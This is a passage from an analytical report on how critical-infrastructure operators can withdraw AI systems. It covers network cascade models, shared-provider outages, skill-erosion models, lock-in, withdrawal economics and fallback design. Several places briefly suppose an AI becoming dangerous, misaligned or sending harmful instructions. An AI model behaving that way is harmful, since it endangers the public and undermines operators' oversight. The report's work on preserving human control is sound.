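| 0 | 75% | Close to 0 |
| 0.2 | 69% | Close to 0 |
| 0.5 | 50% | Close to 0 |
| 0.8 | 29% | 23% |
| 1 | 22% | 31% |

Up to a coupling strength of 0.5, the networks decline gradually, and almost none of them is still working by the time they reach the threshold. Above 0.5, they collapse while a substantial part of them is still working.

At full coupling the threshold here is 22%, lower than the 39% given earlier, because the damage falls on both networks. If each network independently keeps 78% of its nodes, both nodes in a pair survive in about 61% of cases (0.78 × 0.78), which is equivalent to losing 39% of the nodes in one network.

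For AI, coupling strength can stand for the share of sites that stop when the AI does. A pumping station that a crew can run by hand counts as independent, even if it uses AI every day. Suppose 100 sites use AI and 60 of them have a fallback, which gives a coupling strength of 0.4. If 20 of those fallbacks are what Shelby calls fictional, the true figure is 0.6. In the random networks above, that difference is enough to turn a gradual decline into a sudden collapse, and operators could not detect it from their records. A modest error in counting fallbacks can therefore change the kind of failure as well as its size. The boundary of 0.5 belongs to an idealised network, so no operator should adopt it as a target.

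The model also leaves out time. A site with an eight-hour battery can run without the grid during a short outage but not a long one, so coupling strength rises as the outage continues.

### Networks laid out on a map

Random networks link nodes regardless of distance, whereas most power lines and water pipes run between neighbours. Bashan and colleagues represented this with square lattices, in which each node is linked to its four nearest neighbours. A single lattice breaks up gradually, and completely once it has lost about 41% of its nodes, but two coupled lattices collapse suddenly, however weak the coupling between them.

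Coupled lattices are prone to sudden collapse because of how a single lattice breaks. Close to the threshold, a few thin paths hold large regions together, so one more failure can cut off many nodes. If x is the share of nodes left, the chance that one of them still belongs to the main part falls in proportion to (x − 0.593)^(5/36), a curve that becomes vertical at the threshold. Collapse is sudden when each failure causes at least one further failure through the other network. The number of further failures grows with both the coupling strength and the steepness of the curve. Weak coupling keeps that number below one in random networks, where the slope is limited, but the slope for lattices has no limit, so even slight coupling is enough to make the collapse sudden.

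Published collapse thresholds for two fully dependent lattices differ because the studies damaged them differently. Bashan and colleagues damaged both lattices and found that the system collapses when the share of nodes left in each falls below 0.826. In *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Lattice Networks*, Li, Bashan and colleagues (2012) damaged only one and found a threshold of 0.683. The results agree because leaving 0.826 of each lattice is equivalent to leaving 0.826 squared, or about 0.68, of one. The system can therefore lose about 17% of each lattice or 32% of one before it collapses.

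Li and colleagues also found that the decline was gradual rather than sudden, even at full coupling, when each node depended on a partner within about eight steps in the other lattice. Bashan and colleagues had allowed partners anywhere in that lattice. The system was most fragile at around eight steps, where it collapsed after losing only 26% of one lattice. Above that distance, a hole in one lattice could open a hole in the other, and the damage then spread outward from the hole's edge until it had destroyed both lattices. Gross and colleagues report that, under some conditions, removing a small patch of nodes can start such a hole, and that the patch need not be larger in a larger system.

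These results give some support to running AI on site. A controller inside the plant resembles a nearby partner, and a model in a distant data centre resembles a remote one. But in the lattice model every node has its own remote partner, whereas many users of AI share the same few partners.

### One provider behind many services

Sharing a provider makes sites lose their AI at the same time, even if the average rate of failure stays the same. If each of 100 sites is without its AI 1% of the time and their systems fail independently, an average of one site is without AI at any given moment, and the chance that ten or more are is less than one in ten million. If all 100 use the same provider, they all lose their AI together for 1% of the time, which adds up to more than three and a half days a year.

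This is common-mode failure, in which several services fail at once because they share a component or weakness. The failure does not have to spread from one service to the next. As with the ten water utilities, only the sites without a working fallback stop operating.

Common-mode failure can also set off a cascade, because losing a shared provider can disable many services at once and the failure can then spread through the links between services. Two fully dependent random networks with four links per node collapse when one of them loses about 39% of its nodes. If 45% of the stations in one such network needed the same AI provider and had no fallback, a single outage at the provider would immediately exceed that threshold. If the stations used independent systems, that many would almost never fail together.

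Bashan and colleagues studied a related arrangement, in which a central lattice and several outer ones depend on each other. With only a few outer lattices, all of them collapse together with the centre. With many, the centre collapses while the damage is still light, and the outer lattices survive, losing only the nodes that depended on it. The comparison with an AI provider and its customers is loose, because the central lattice fails through its dependence on the outer ones, whereas a provider may withdraw a model because of a government order. The study still gives a useful condition for survival, which is that an otherwise undamaged lattice keeps its main part if fewer than about 41% of its nodes, scattered at random, fail along with the provider.

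When utilities share an AI provider, their fallbacks may also fail together, even if each would pass a test on its own. A utility that withdraws its AI alone can borrow operators from its neighbours or hire the contractors they all use. If a compromised model forces every utility in the region to withdraw in the same week, none has operators to spare and all want the same contractors.

In their 2026 review, Thapa and colleagues extend the analysis of cascades to AI, arguing that older models of interdependence leave out connections made through software, shared models and shared data. For instance, a corrupted demand forecast might lead a grid operator to schedule the wrong generators, which could overload equipment and trip its protective relays. AI systems that protect neighbouring sites might also react to one another and amplify a disturbance. Such failures could develop faster than people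 can respond.

Their review classifies these risks but does not calculate thresholds that could be compared with Buldyrev's. Only 23 of its sources concern how failures spread between systems, compared with 157 on the new capabilities that AI gives attackers and defenders. Cascades that AI carries from one sector to another are plausible but poorly documented. The case for taking common-mode failure seriously is stronger, because such a failure requires only a shared provider and customers without working fallbacks.

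### When more connection reduces the risk

Engineers object that electricity does not behave as these models assume. When a line fails, its power shifts to every available path, not just the nearest line, and may overload a line hundreds of miles away. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern US grid to test how much this matters. They compared the size of each blackout with the number of generators each point could still reach, a measure based only on the map of connections.

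The correlation between the share of connections to generators lost and blackout size was 0.48 across all simulations and 0.21 when the failures were random. Lost connections therefore accounted for about 23% of the variation in blackout size across all simulations, and about 4% when failures were random. Many disturbances that cut less than 10% of the connections caused very large blackouts. Losing ten random nodes blacked out 20% of demand on average, while losing the ten that carried the most power blacked out 72%. Hines and colleagues concluded that maps of connections reveal general trends but can mislead when used alone. They can make a grid look either safer or more fragile than it is.

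Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, found that some connection between networks is better than none. In their model, a node that exceeds its capacity passes its load to its neighbours, which may then exceed theirs. Raising the share of nodes with a link to the other network from 0.05% to 7.5% cut the chance of a cascade covering more than half of a network by 70%, because the other network absorbed some of the load. Further links raised the chance again, since each network then received more of the other's overloads and the whole system carried more load. Cascades across both networks also became larger. A grid owner who chose the best number of links for one grid could therefore increase the danger to the two together.

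These findings are compatible with Buldyrev's because the links have different effects. Hu, Ksherim and colleagues (2011), in *Percolation in Interdependent and Interconnected Networks*, distinguish connectivity links, which make a system sturdier by offering another route, from dependency links, which make it more fragile by passing on failures. An airport and a railway have both kinds. Passengers can take a train when the airport closes, but the airport loses traffic when the trains stop.

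A utility that adds a second AI provider reduces its risk if either provider can do all the work, because the second is then an alternative route. If the utility divides the work so that it needs both, it has added a dependency, and a failure at either provider can disrupt the work.

Korkali and colleagues pose the most serious challenge to the view that coupling is dangerous. They simulated a 2,383-node model of the Polish power grid linked to a communications network that let a control centre detect overloads and cut demand or generation to stop a cascade. In the most pessimistic of three versions, generators and customers at a site went offline as soon as the site lost communications, and more coupling made the grid more fragile. In the other two, a site without communications continued under local control, and the grid became steadily more robust as coupling increased, even when power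 cuts could disable parts of the communications network. A simple model of the kind Buldyrev proposed produced the opposite result because it included the harm connections can do but left out their benefits.

For AI, the result depends on what the equipment does when the AI stops communicating. If a substation falls back to local control, it keeps running without the AI, although the grid loses some protection against the next disturbance. If the substation shuts down, every site that adopts the AI adds to the danger. Designers can largely decide which of these happens before they install anything. The simulation assumes that the control centre always chooses the best available action, so it does not cover an AI that sends harmful instructions, which is one of the main reasons an operator might need to withdraw it.

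### When repair depends on another system

The delayed repairs in Italy are an example of what Danziger and Barabási call recovery coupling, where one system's failure slows the repair of another without causing the original damage. For example, a flooded road can keep a repair crew from reaching a broken power line.

The evidence for recovery coupling is better than the evidence for cascades between networks. In 2019, Danziger and Barabási collected records of more than five million US power outages from the live maps that utilities publish. For most utilities, repairs rose in proportion to outages 95% of the time, so twice as many outages meant twice as many repairs in the same period. After severe storms and other large disruptions, repairs often fell well short of that proportion.

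To test whether a shortage of crews could explain the shortfall, the researchers looked at Tropical Storm Imelda, which flooded roads around Houston in September 2019. Within ten hours, crews had fixed more than 95% of outages over 30 km from a flooded road, but 60% of those within 5 km. This difference is difficult to explain by a lack of crews alone, which should have slowed repairs across the whole area. However, the flooding may also have done worse damage to equipment near those roads, and a comparison by distance cannot rule that out.

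In their model, the repair rate is r = r₀(1 − α(1 − y)), where r₀ is the normal rate, y is the share of the nearby supporting network that works, and α measures how much repairs depend on that network. If α is 0.8 and half of the roads are impassable, crews work at 60% of their normal rate. When two networks each need the other for repairs, the model can settle into two states. In one, most of both networks works, and the system recovers from small disruptions. In the other, everything has failed, and nobody can repair either network without the other. A large enough disaster can push the system from the first state into the second, even if crews could easily have kept up with ordinary damage. Power companies prepare for a similar problem by planning how to restart a grid with no outside supply.

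AI can become part of such a loop. Suppose an electric utility uses a cloud model to locate faults and assign repair crews, and a storm cuts power to the model's data centre or to the network linking it to the utility. The utility needs the model to restore power quickly but can't use it until power is restored. Dispatchers can break the loop if they can still find faults from paper maps and reach crews by radio.

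Losing that AI on a calm day would cut off no customers, but losing it during a storm could prolong thousands of outages. A test during normal service would therefore not reveal the dependence, so an operator also needs to rehearse the withdrawal under emergency conditions, with some roads closed and the telephones out of use.

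## Models of when withdrawal becomes too costly or impossible

Network models treat coupling strength as fixed, but an operator's dependence on AI grows over the years as experienced staff retire and old equipment is scrapped. Eventually the operator may be unable to withdraw the AI. Handing work to an AI does not by itself make withdrawal impossible because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the AI and institutions able to change the arrangement. An operator can lose the ability to withdraw in at least four ways, some much easier to reverse than others.

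### Four points of no return

Staff may lose the skills to do the work. Retraining restores them, but how long it takes depends on who is left. Someone who ran a pumping station for ten years and then stopped will usually relearn the job quickly. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026), a theoretical paper on how people surrender autonomy to AI, cites a century of memory research showing that relearning is substantially faster than learning for the first time. A new recruit has to learn the job from scratch, which may take years, or longer if everyone who could teach it has retired.

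An operator may also scrap the equipment that people used to run the system by hand. Suppose a water utility has removed the hand controls from 200 pumping stations. If two crews can each refit one station a week, the job takes 100 weeks once the parts arrive. If no manufacturer still makes the parts, someone has to design and test new ones first. Governments that ordered Huawei equipment removed from their telephone networks allowed years for a comparable job. Delays add up when one task has to wait for another. If staff need six months of training on the new controls and begin only when the last station is ready, recovery takes nearly two and a half years.

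Sometimes a service grows too large for people to run by hand. An electricity company might use AI to coordinate 50,000 home batteries. If one dispatcher could manage 50 of them, replacing the AI would require 1,000 dispatchers on every shift. This problem doesn't come from lost skills, because people never did the job by hand at that scale. Conventional software might take over, but building and testing it could take months or years. The company could also simplify the service by having every battery charge and discharge at fixed hours. That change might take a day if the batteries already store a default schedule, and much longer if engineers have to update each one.

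Finally, those in charge may be unwilling to accept the consequences of withdrawal, even if they have the people and equipment to do it. A utility may reach this point long before it loses the ability to withdraw its AI. This unwillingness can last for decades, though an accident or a new law can end it overnight.

### The enrichment paradox

Most of the recent mathematical work concerns skills. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) argues that a better AI can destabilise the skills of the people who use it, because they hand over more work and stop practising. The model is named after a finding in ecology that a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey.

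The model makes three assumptions: people need some existing skill in order to learn more, they learn only by practising, and they forget what they do not practise. Let S be people's skill, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence, and D the share of the work they delegate to AI. Skill changes at the rate

dS/dt = α(S + ε)(1 − S)(1 − D) − βSD.

The first part is learning, which is proportional to the learning rate α and to the share of work people still do themselves, 1 − D. Learning slows near full competence, because of the factor 1 − S, and when people know very little, because of the factor S + ε. The constant ε is 0.01, which allows for a little learning from nothing. The second part is forgetting, at a rate β. In the main simulations, α is 0.05 and β is 0.03. Someone with a skill of 0.8 who delegates a tenth of the work therefore gains about 0.007 per time step through practice and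 loses about 0.002 through forgetting, so the skill grows. If the same person delegates half the work, the gain drops to 0.004, the loss rises to 0.012, and the skill declines.

A second equation describes how much people delegate:

dD/dt = γ(K − S)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄.

K is the AI's ability, where 1 means expert level. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when their colleagues delegate more. The parameter γ is their sensitivity to the AI's advantage, D̄ is the average level of delegation, and δ is the strength of the social pressure. The factor D(1 − D) keeps D between 0 and 1.

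When K is below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes. People either keep all their skill and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and have no skill left. Which outcome they reach depends on where they start.

To find out when skill collapses, Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with random variation, at 50 levels of AI ability (K). Average skill ended above 0.80 when K was below 0.80. It was 0.594 at K = 0.85, 0.162 at K = 0.90 and 0.045 at K = 0.95. The decline was steepest near K = 0.85, which they call the critical threshold.

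### How much of the model rests on data

The best-supported parameter is the forgetting rate, which Park and colleagues estimated from four earlier studies. One found that experienced doctors detected 21% fewer precancerous growths after 12 weeks of AI-assisted colonoscopy. The others were of students using GPT-4, drivers using satellite navigation and airline pilots using autopilots. Each estimate comes from a single figure for overall decline, so it cannot be used to check whether skill declined along the curve the model assumes. For the pilots, Park and colleagues also treated a 38% failure rate on a test as a 38% loss of skill, which is a rough substitution.

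If the decline continued at the same rate, the doctors would lose half their skill in about eight months and the pilots in about 29 years. Nobody has made a similar estimate for people who run pumps or power grids.

The sensitivity to AI, the social pressure and the share of tasks that AI can do are all assumptions, but Park and colleagues fitted the learning and forgetting rates to the mathematics scores of 15 countries from 2003 to 2022, using internet access as a stand-in for delegation. The fit is close, but much else changed in schools over those years. The fit also tests only the first equation, because the researchers supplied the level of delegation instead of calculating it from the second. They accept that the threshold is a hypothesis until someone follows people's skills over time.

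Varying one parameter at a time moved the threshold between about 0.82 and 0.92, which Park and colleagues regard as evidence of robustness. However, the simulated people always started with an average skill of about 0.8 and delegated about a tenth of their work. With the parameters above and K = 0.85, the equations put the tipping point at a skill of 0.94 and a delegation of 9%, so those people started past it. When Park and colleagues solved the equations for people who started with a skill of 0.95 and delegated 2%, skill stayed near 1 at every level of AI ability below 1. The threshold of 0.85 therefore reflects the workforce's starting skill and delegation as much as it reflects AI.

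It is also unclear how to measure K for a real job. Park and colleagues divide an AI's scores on tests such as medical and law exams by human experts' scores. GPT-4 reached 0.86 on this measure in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 two years later. If the threshold applied to every job, AI would have passed it more than three years ago. But a model's score on a medical exam is weak evidence of how well it can run a water network.

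### How long lost skill takes to return

Park and colleagues describe the state of full delegation as nearly impossible to leave, and write that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover. Their own equations support a milder conclusion. The low-skill state traps people only while the AI is available, because they go on delegating. If someone removes the AI, D becomes zero and skill rises from any starting point. The time it takes to climb from S₀ to S₁ is

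t = ln[(S₁ + ε)(1 − S₀) / ((S₀ + ε)(1 − S₁))] / (α(1 + ε)).

In Park and colleagues' model, going from no skill to half of full competence takes about 92 time steps, though their paper gives 2,000 in one place and 78 in another. People who delegate everything fall from full competence to half in 23 steps, which is about four times as fast, far from the "orders of magnitude" the paper describes. The simulations don't specify the length of a step. If it is a week, recovery takes 21 months, and if it is a month, nearly eight years. The slower learning rate fitted to the school scores gives about 350 years, but that rate describes how national averages drift, which is a poor guide to how fast a person in training improves. The model also omits the advantage that former practitioners have in relearning.

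Raising skill from zero to 0.1 takes more than half of the 92 steps. A workforce that still has a skill of 0.2 when the AI is withdrawn needs only 27 steps to reach half of full competence. A small core of competent people is therefore disproportionately valuable to an operator.

This changes how to interpret the best-known policy result, which concerns reserving some tasks for people to do without AI. In Park and colleagues' simulations with K = 0.9, reserving 20% of tasks raised final skill from 0.159 with no policy to 0.305, a 92% increase. They write in their introduction that this preserves most of people's skill, but 0.305 is less than a third of full competence and well below the 0.8 at which people started. Preserving half of full competence required reserving 40% of tasks. The 20% rule looks better as preparation for withdrawal, because by the formula above it halves the time needed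 to return to half of full competence, from 32 steps to 16.

Interruptions to the AI have a similar effect. In the simulation, final skill was 0.346 when the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time and 0.127 when it never failed. An operator could get the same practice from drills planned for times when a mistake would do little harm.

### Why no single threshold fits everyone

In other models, people can also become stuck in a low-skill state, but these models give no reason to expect a universal threshold. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) modelled people who rely on AI more whenever its work turns out better than their own. They proved that a curve separates the starting levels of skill and delegation that lead to full skill from those that lead to dependence. The more skilled people are at the start, the more they can delegate without crossing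 the curve. A more capable AI reduces the amount they can safely delegate. Any starting combination of skill and delegation leads to dependence if the AI is capable enough, so each workforce has its own threshold.

Huang and Vishnoi also found that the tipping point disappears if the level of delegation is fixed. Skill then settles at (1 − D)/(1 − D + cD), where D is the share of work delegated and c is the speed of forgetting relative to learning. With c = 2, their default, people who delegate 20% of their work keep 67% of their skill, those who delegate half keep 33%, and those who delegate 80% keep 11%. An operator could therefore prevent a runaway decline by setting the AI's share of the work in the rota instead of letting each shift decide, but staff could still lose most of their skill if that share were too high.

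Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models when people would go back to working without AI. People in the model copy colleagues who do better. If an expert's unaided work is worth 1, experts adopt AI only when AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. Once everyone relies on AI, they go back only when AI-assisted work is worth much less, below 0.32 with the default settings. Between these two values, people keep working the way they already do. They may keep using an AI that is worse than an expert because they are no longer experts themselves.

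Doubling the speed at which people relearn raises the lower level from 0.32 to 0.49, so the AI does not have to become as bad before people stop using it. The speed of forgetting does not affect either level, but a population tips more easily when people forget faster. With AI worth 0.6, the tipping point is 71% of people using AI if they forget slowly and 48% if they forget four times as fast.

A temporary advantage can have a permanent effect. Lambiotte raised the value of AI from 0.6 to 1.2 for a limited time, as a period of low prices might. All 20 simulated populations went back to working without AI when the increase lasted 15 time units, but none did when it lasted 17. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, this threshold is roughly four months, which is shorter than many software contracts.

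Neither model is calibrated to real workplaces, so operators should not base plans on their numbers. Both assume that people choose how much to use AI, whereas a government order or a failed provider leaves them no choice. Even in a forced withdrawal, the speed of relearning determines how long the service stays below its minimum level.

### Lock-in across an industry

An operator's ability to go back also depends on what the rest of its industry has done. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed how early chance events can leave an industry stuck with a technology. The cause is increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more useful to each adopter as others adopt it. For example, a track gauge is more useful to a railway if the lines it connects to use the same one.

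Arthur set out the model in an earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the buyers prefer A and half prefer B. A buyer who prefers A gets a payoff of a + rn from choosing A and b + rm from choosing B, where a is greater than b, n and m are the numbers of earlier buyers who chose A and B, and r is the benefit that each of them adds. This buyer chooses B instead once B's lead, m − n, exceeds (a − b)/r.

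Suppose a buyer's natural preference is worth 10 points and each earlier adopter adds half a point. Until one technology leads by more than 20 adopters, all buyers choose the one they naturally prefer, and the lead changes at random, like the difference between heads and tails in a series of coin flips. Once the lead exceeds 20, which takes about 440 purchases on average, all buyers choose the leader and the other technology never sells again. The subsidy needed to persuade a buyer who naturally prefers the losing technology to choose it then grows with the lead, from 40 points at a lead of 100 to 90 points at a lead of 200, so a modest tax or subsidy that would have worked early has no effect later.

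The fallback could be the losing technology in infrastructure. As more water utilities buy AI control systems, vendors improve them, consultants learn to install them and colleges teach them. Fewer buyers remain for manual controls, so manufacturers stop making them and training courses close. Even a utility that maintained its manual controls may then be unable to get spare parts or recruit trained operators.

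The comparison is imperfect because Arthur's buyers never change their minds, while real utilities replace equipment every decade or two. Economists also tend to use "lock-in" more narrowly than engineers do. In economics, it means being stuck with something inferior when a better alternative exists, according to an article published by FindLaw. If AI runs pumps better than people do, an industry that cannot go back to human operators is not locked in by that definition, but it has still lost the fallback it would need if the AI fails or has to be withdrawn.

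### Acting before the evidence arrives

Arthur's model implies that intervention is easiest at the start, when people know least about a technology's effects. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that too little is known early on about harmful consequences to justify control, and that by the time they are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Besides knowledge, control requires technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to win political support, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article. By the time a regulator learns that an AI is dangerous, for example, it may have lost the engineers who could have replaced the system.

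*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. Genus and Stirling write that people often cite him for the dilemma and neglect his remedies. These include keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that still perform tolerably when people make mistakes, and managing how entrenched a technology becomes. He also favoured many small units over a few large, specialised ones, because small units make later changes easier. A grid company following this advice might run its home batteries in 50 separate groups, each with its own simple fallback schedule.

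Fallback capacity avoids part of the dilemma because an operator can prepare it without predicting what will go wrong. The same crew can take over whether the AI becomes inaccurate, an attacker compromises it or its provider shuts down. The operator still needs to know early how much the crew is worth.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher modeled the decision to develop a natural area when the development could not be undone and its costs might become clearer later. Comparing the benefits and costs expected today makes development look better than it is, because it ignores the value of being able to decide after learning more.

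Suppose a water utility can scrap its hand controls now or keep them for ten years at $1 million a year. There is a 20% chance that the AI will prove unfit, in which case the hand controls will save $40 million. Committing to keep them for all ten years would lose $2 million on average, because the expected benefit is $8 million and the total cost is $10 million. But if the utility will know after one year whether the AI is fit, it can pay $1 million to keep the controls for that year, scrap them if the AI is fit, and otherwise pay the other $9 million and save $40 million. The expected gain from waiting is 0.2 × (40 − 9) − 1, or $5.2 million, so the utility should keep the controls for the first year.

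This gain depends on the utility learning something during the year, which requires checking its AI against known cases. If the provider keeps updating the AI, the utility may have to renew the option every year, and the total cost could approach the $10 million that made scrapping look attractive.

### When a decision-maker would choose to withdraw

An operator that has kept its crews and equipment may still decide against using them. Suppose that continuing to use an AI risks a harm of size H with probability p, and that withdrawing it costs C. A decision-maker who compares the two will withdraw when

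pH > C.

Suppose keeping an AI in place could cause a loss of H, and withdrawing it would cause a loss of C. If H is 100 and C is 2, a 2% chance of harm is enough to justify withdrawal. If C rises to 40, the chance has to reach 40%. People then need much stronger evidence before they will act, even though the AI is no safer than before. They may not get that evidence in time, because the clearest evidence that an AI is dangerous is often the harm it causes.

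C includes all the expenses and losses that withdrawal would cause, such as overtime, lost output, and any shortfall below minimum service, so it rises with dependence on the AI. It also includes the harm the AI was preventing, which may be large.

The point at which a utility withdraws its AI depends on how much of the damage from a failure it would have to pay for. Suppose withdrawal would cost the utility 20 and a failure would do 100 in damage, with 75 of that falling on homes and businesses that the utility does not have to compensate. For society as a whole, withdrawal is worthwhile once the chance of failure passes 20%. The utility would lose only 25 in a failure, so it waits until the chance passes 80%. A regulator can narrow this gap by making the utility liable for more of the damage or by sharing the cost of withdrawal.

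A high withdrawal cost, C, also weakens the operator's position with its supplier, because a supplier that knows its customer cannot leave has less reason to fix faults quickly or hold prices down. Keeping C low and rehearsing withdrawal thoroughly can therefore be useful even if the operator never withdraws.

### The comparison with banks

Governments have faced the same problem with large banks. In 1984 the US government rescued Continental Illinois, one of the country's ten largest banks, because regulators feared that its collapse would bring down others. People began to describe such banks as too big to fail. In the inequality, C was so large that hardly any misconduct or loss would persuade a government to let the bank fail. Lenders understood this and charged big banks less interest, which encouraged the banks to take more risk. In September 2008 the US government let the investment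 bank Lehman Brothers fail, and the resulting panic was so severe that the government rescued the insurer AIG the next day.

The response was to try to make bank failures less damaging. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires large US banks to write resolution plans, or living wills, which explain how each could go through bankruptcy quickly without wrecking the financial system. In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation judged the plans of five of the eight largest banks not credible, among them JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, and gave them until October to correct the faults. If a bank failed to do so, the regulators could impose stricter capital rules and eventually make it sell parts of its business. Four of the five had satisfied the regulators by the end of the year.

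A similar rule would require a utility to show how it would maintain minimum service without each critical AI system, and would let a regulator reject the plan. The banks' experience suggests that the power to reject plans matters, since five of the largest and best-advised companies in the country submitted plans that regulators did not find credible.

The comparison with banks also suggests that an approved plan may go unused. When Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a plan for resolving it. They instead arranged a takeover by its rival UBS, backed by public guarantees, because they feared the effect of resolution on markets. Officials in an emergency may similarly prefer to patch a suspect AI and leave it running. Utilities are also at a disadvantage compared with banks, because regulators can cover a bank's losses over a weekend by cancelling some of its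 debts, but a utility can't train pump operators that quickly.

### The case against paying for fallback

Keeping people and equipment ready for an event that may never happen costs money every year. A water utility that spends $5 million a year on standby crews cannot spend that money on replacing old pipes, which burst far more often than AI systems have to be withdrawn. If the AI also prevents accidents, every drill without it exposes customers to some of the risk that the utility bought it to reduce. Doing 20% of the work by hand would be hard to defend in a hospital where AI catches tumours that doctors miss.

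False alarms add to the cost. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of becoming dangerous in a given year. The operator's monitoring catches 90% of dangerous systems but also raises an alarm in 5% of years when nothing is wrong. About 15% of alarms are then genuine. With H at 100, an operator should withdraw the AI after an alarm if doing so costs 2, but not if it costs 40. An operator with a good fallback will therefore withdraw a safe AI between five and six times for every dangerous one. Staff and customers may lose patience, and a later alarm may be ignored.

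The same figures give the value of a fallback. Without one, withdrawal costs 40, so the operator ignores alarms and faces an expected harm of 1 a year. With one, withdrawal costs 2 and the operator acts on every alarm. If withdrawing prevents the harm whenever the alarm is genuine, the expected cost of withdrawals and missed dangers is about 0.22 a year. The fallback is therefore worth buying at any price below about 0.78 a year, or just under 1% of the harm it guards against. If the AI has only a 0.1% chance of becoming dangerous, however, fewer than 2% of alarms are genuine. Withdrawing is then a mistake even at a cost of 2, so the fallback is worth nothing for this purpose.

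Opponents of universal fallback requirements therefore have a sound argument where danger is very unlikely and alarms are unreliable. The argument is weaker for outages, government orders and bankrupt providers, because the AI is already unavailable and the operator does not have to decide whether to act on an alarm. Whether customers have water then depends on the fallback. The likelihood of these events is also easier to estimate than that of misaligned behaviour, since cloud providers have outages every year. The argument is weaker still if the operator only has to maintain its minimum service, which may need a fraction of the usual staff.

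Pendleton and colleagues answer the objection about cost by arguing that the hundreds of billions of dollars private investors are expected to put into AI are enough to fund resilience measures too. But most of that money will go to AI companies and data centres, while utilities and their customers would normally pay for standby crews. Unless regulators change who pays, the operators with the smallest budgets will have the strongest reason to stop maintaining their fallbacks.

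## Engineering analysis: what takes over, and in what order to shut down

When an operator withdraws an AI, its work can pass to people, conventional software, an earlier or weaker AI model, or a model from another provider. These fallbacks differ in how quickly they can take over, how much of the service they can deliver, and which failures they share with the AI they replace.

### Four possible replacements

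The table gives rough comparisons and assumes that the operator has already prepared and tested the replacement.

| Replacement | Time to take over | Level of service | Failures it may share with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human operators | Minutes to hours | Usually reduced | Faulty sensors and screens; too few staff in a wider crisis |
| Conventional software | Seconds, if already running | Reduced but predictable | Faulty sensors, networks and power |
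| Earlier or weaker model | Seconds to minutes | Near normal for routine work | Loss of the provider, corrupted data, similar security flaws |
| Second provider | Minutes | Near normal | Corrupted data, a common cloud host, similar errors |

Human operators do not share the AI's software faults, but they often rely on the same sensors and may lose tools when the AI is withdrawn. In a chemical plant where AI sorts the alarms and suggests settings, operators would still have their gauges, wired alarms and written procedures after a withdrawal. But they would face a longer, unsorted list of alarms just as they took on more work. Experiments are needed to test whether they would still have the skill to cope.

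Conventional software can run alongside the AI all the time, so it can take over in seconds. A simple controller might fill a reservoir every night and let it drain by day, using more electricity than the AI would but still supplying water. Someone has to update the controller's rules as the network changes, just as a bank has to maintain the old payment-monitoring rules it keeps as a backup to a new model.

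An earlier model is most useful after a faulty update. Automatic switching between models already exists. Perez notes that Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A second provider also covers the loss of the first. To make that switch practical, Shelby advises firms to use an interface that works with several providers and to avoid features that only one offers.

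A second model may make the same mistakes as the first. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on safety in autonomous systems, warns that duplicating computer systems leaves them open to correlated faults and design faults, both common in machine-learning components. It favours backups that use different methods or different sensors.

A backup is much less effective if even a small share of the AI's failures also disable it. Suppose an AI and its backup are each unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are out for about 53 minutes a year. If one in ten of the AI's failures also disables the backup, both are out for about nine and a half hours. Nearly nine of those hours would remain even if the backup never failed on its own, so the operator would gain more by removing the shared cause than by buying a more reliable backup.

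### Weaker models or no AI at all

Some people who work on AI safety propose that providers keep an older, weaker model ready that they trust more. If a provider learned that its newest model was dangerous, it would notify customers and send their requests to the older one, using instructions it had already adapted and tested. Customers would add human checks until the provider had fixed the newer model. The switch would be fast and could cover work that people cannot do by hand, such as coordinating 50,000 home batteries.

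Perez instead argues for fallbacks that need no AI. Where an agent controls physical equipment, the manufacturer would have to fit a clearly marked manual control that let anyone present start a safe stop without a password or technical knowledge. Hospitals, banks and utilities would be required to maintain a defined minimum service during an interruption, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies. They would also keep offline copies of essential records and test that they could restore them.

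The better proposal depends on the reason for the withdrawal. A weaker model works well after a bad update, but it doesn't help when the provider's data centre is down or an attacker has corrupted the data that both models read. Staff also get no practice at doing the work, because another AI always does it. An operator can use both proposals, with the weaker model keeping service close to normal and a method without AI guaranteeing the minimum. The method without AI is then cheaper than it sounds, because it doesn't have to match the AI's performance.

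The most detailed proposal for testing a fallback would require a chemical plant to show that it could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and with its current staff. AI already controls some equipment in chemical plants. In a 35-day trial, the control-system maker Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let an AI run part of a plant while separate safety systems stayed in place.

Staff would start the fallback when a written trigger was met. The triggers would include corrupted data or unstable control by the AI, pressure or temperature approaching the level at which the plant shuts down automatically, and an operator's judgement that the AI's recommendations do not match what the plant is doing. Control-room operators could switch the AI off without waiting for a specialist. Shift supervisors would decide how long to leave it off, and security staff would investigate but could not veto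 an urgent decision.

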